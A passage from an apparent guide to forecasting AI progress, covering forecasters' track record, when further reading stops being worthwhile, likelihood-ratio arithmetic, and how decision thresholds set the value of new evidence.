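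AI progress may be an especially difficult subject for AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. An analyst would need a system to answer such questions well to help decide in advance how far a new finding should move a forecast. Until there are better tests, a system's answer about 2028 belongs in the log as one more opinion, with its sources traced like anyone else's.

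### When to stop, and when to keep going

A reasonable rule is to stop reading when a batch of items from new original sources, including some by people who disagree with the forecast, has moved the forecast by less than two or three percentage points in total. The threshold is arbitrary, but the rule uses a batch because small changes can add up. Twenty independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, would together raise a 20% forecast to about 40%. Each would move it by only about one point, so an analyst who stopped after the first few would miss most of a justified rise.

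A forecast can also stop changing because the analyst has stopped responding to new evidence, as Oskamp's judges may have done. To check for this, the analyst can make a fresh forecast from the log alone, which should be close to the current one. If it isn't, either the evidence has had too little effect on the current forecast or the ratios in the log are wrong.

People tend to read too much of the wrong material. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three clues, the participants bought too many weak clues and too few strong ones. For someone following AI, a strong clue might be a long technical report with original data, and the weak ones might be the thirty posts about it. Reading only the report would often be better than reading the posts.

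More reading helps most when the analyst doesn't yet know what they are forecasting. A milestone's definition can change the forecast more than months of debate, as the 2022 tournament showed for AGI, so an hour spent on the exact wording may help more than a week of reading news. Reading also helps when the analyst has never looked at the relevant trend or checked its latest figures.

The value of further reading also depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose a foundation will pay for an urgent training programme only if the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is above 30%. If the analyst's forecast is 27%, new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.16 would change the decision, so another week of careful reading could easily be worth the time. If the foundation would act only above 80%, the new evidence would need a combined ratio of nearly 11. Unless the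 analyst knows of an unread source that might be that strong, they can stop reading and set a date to look again.
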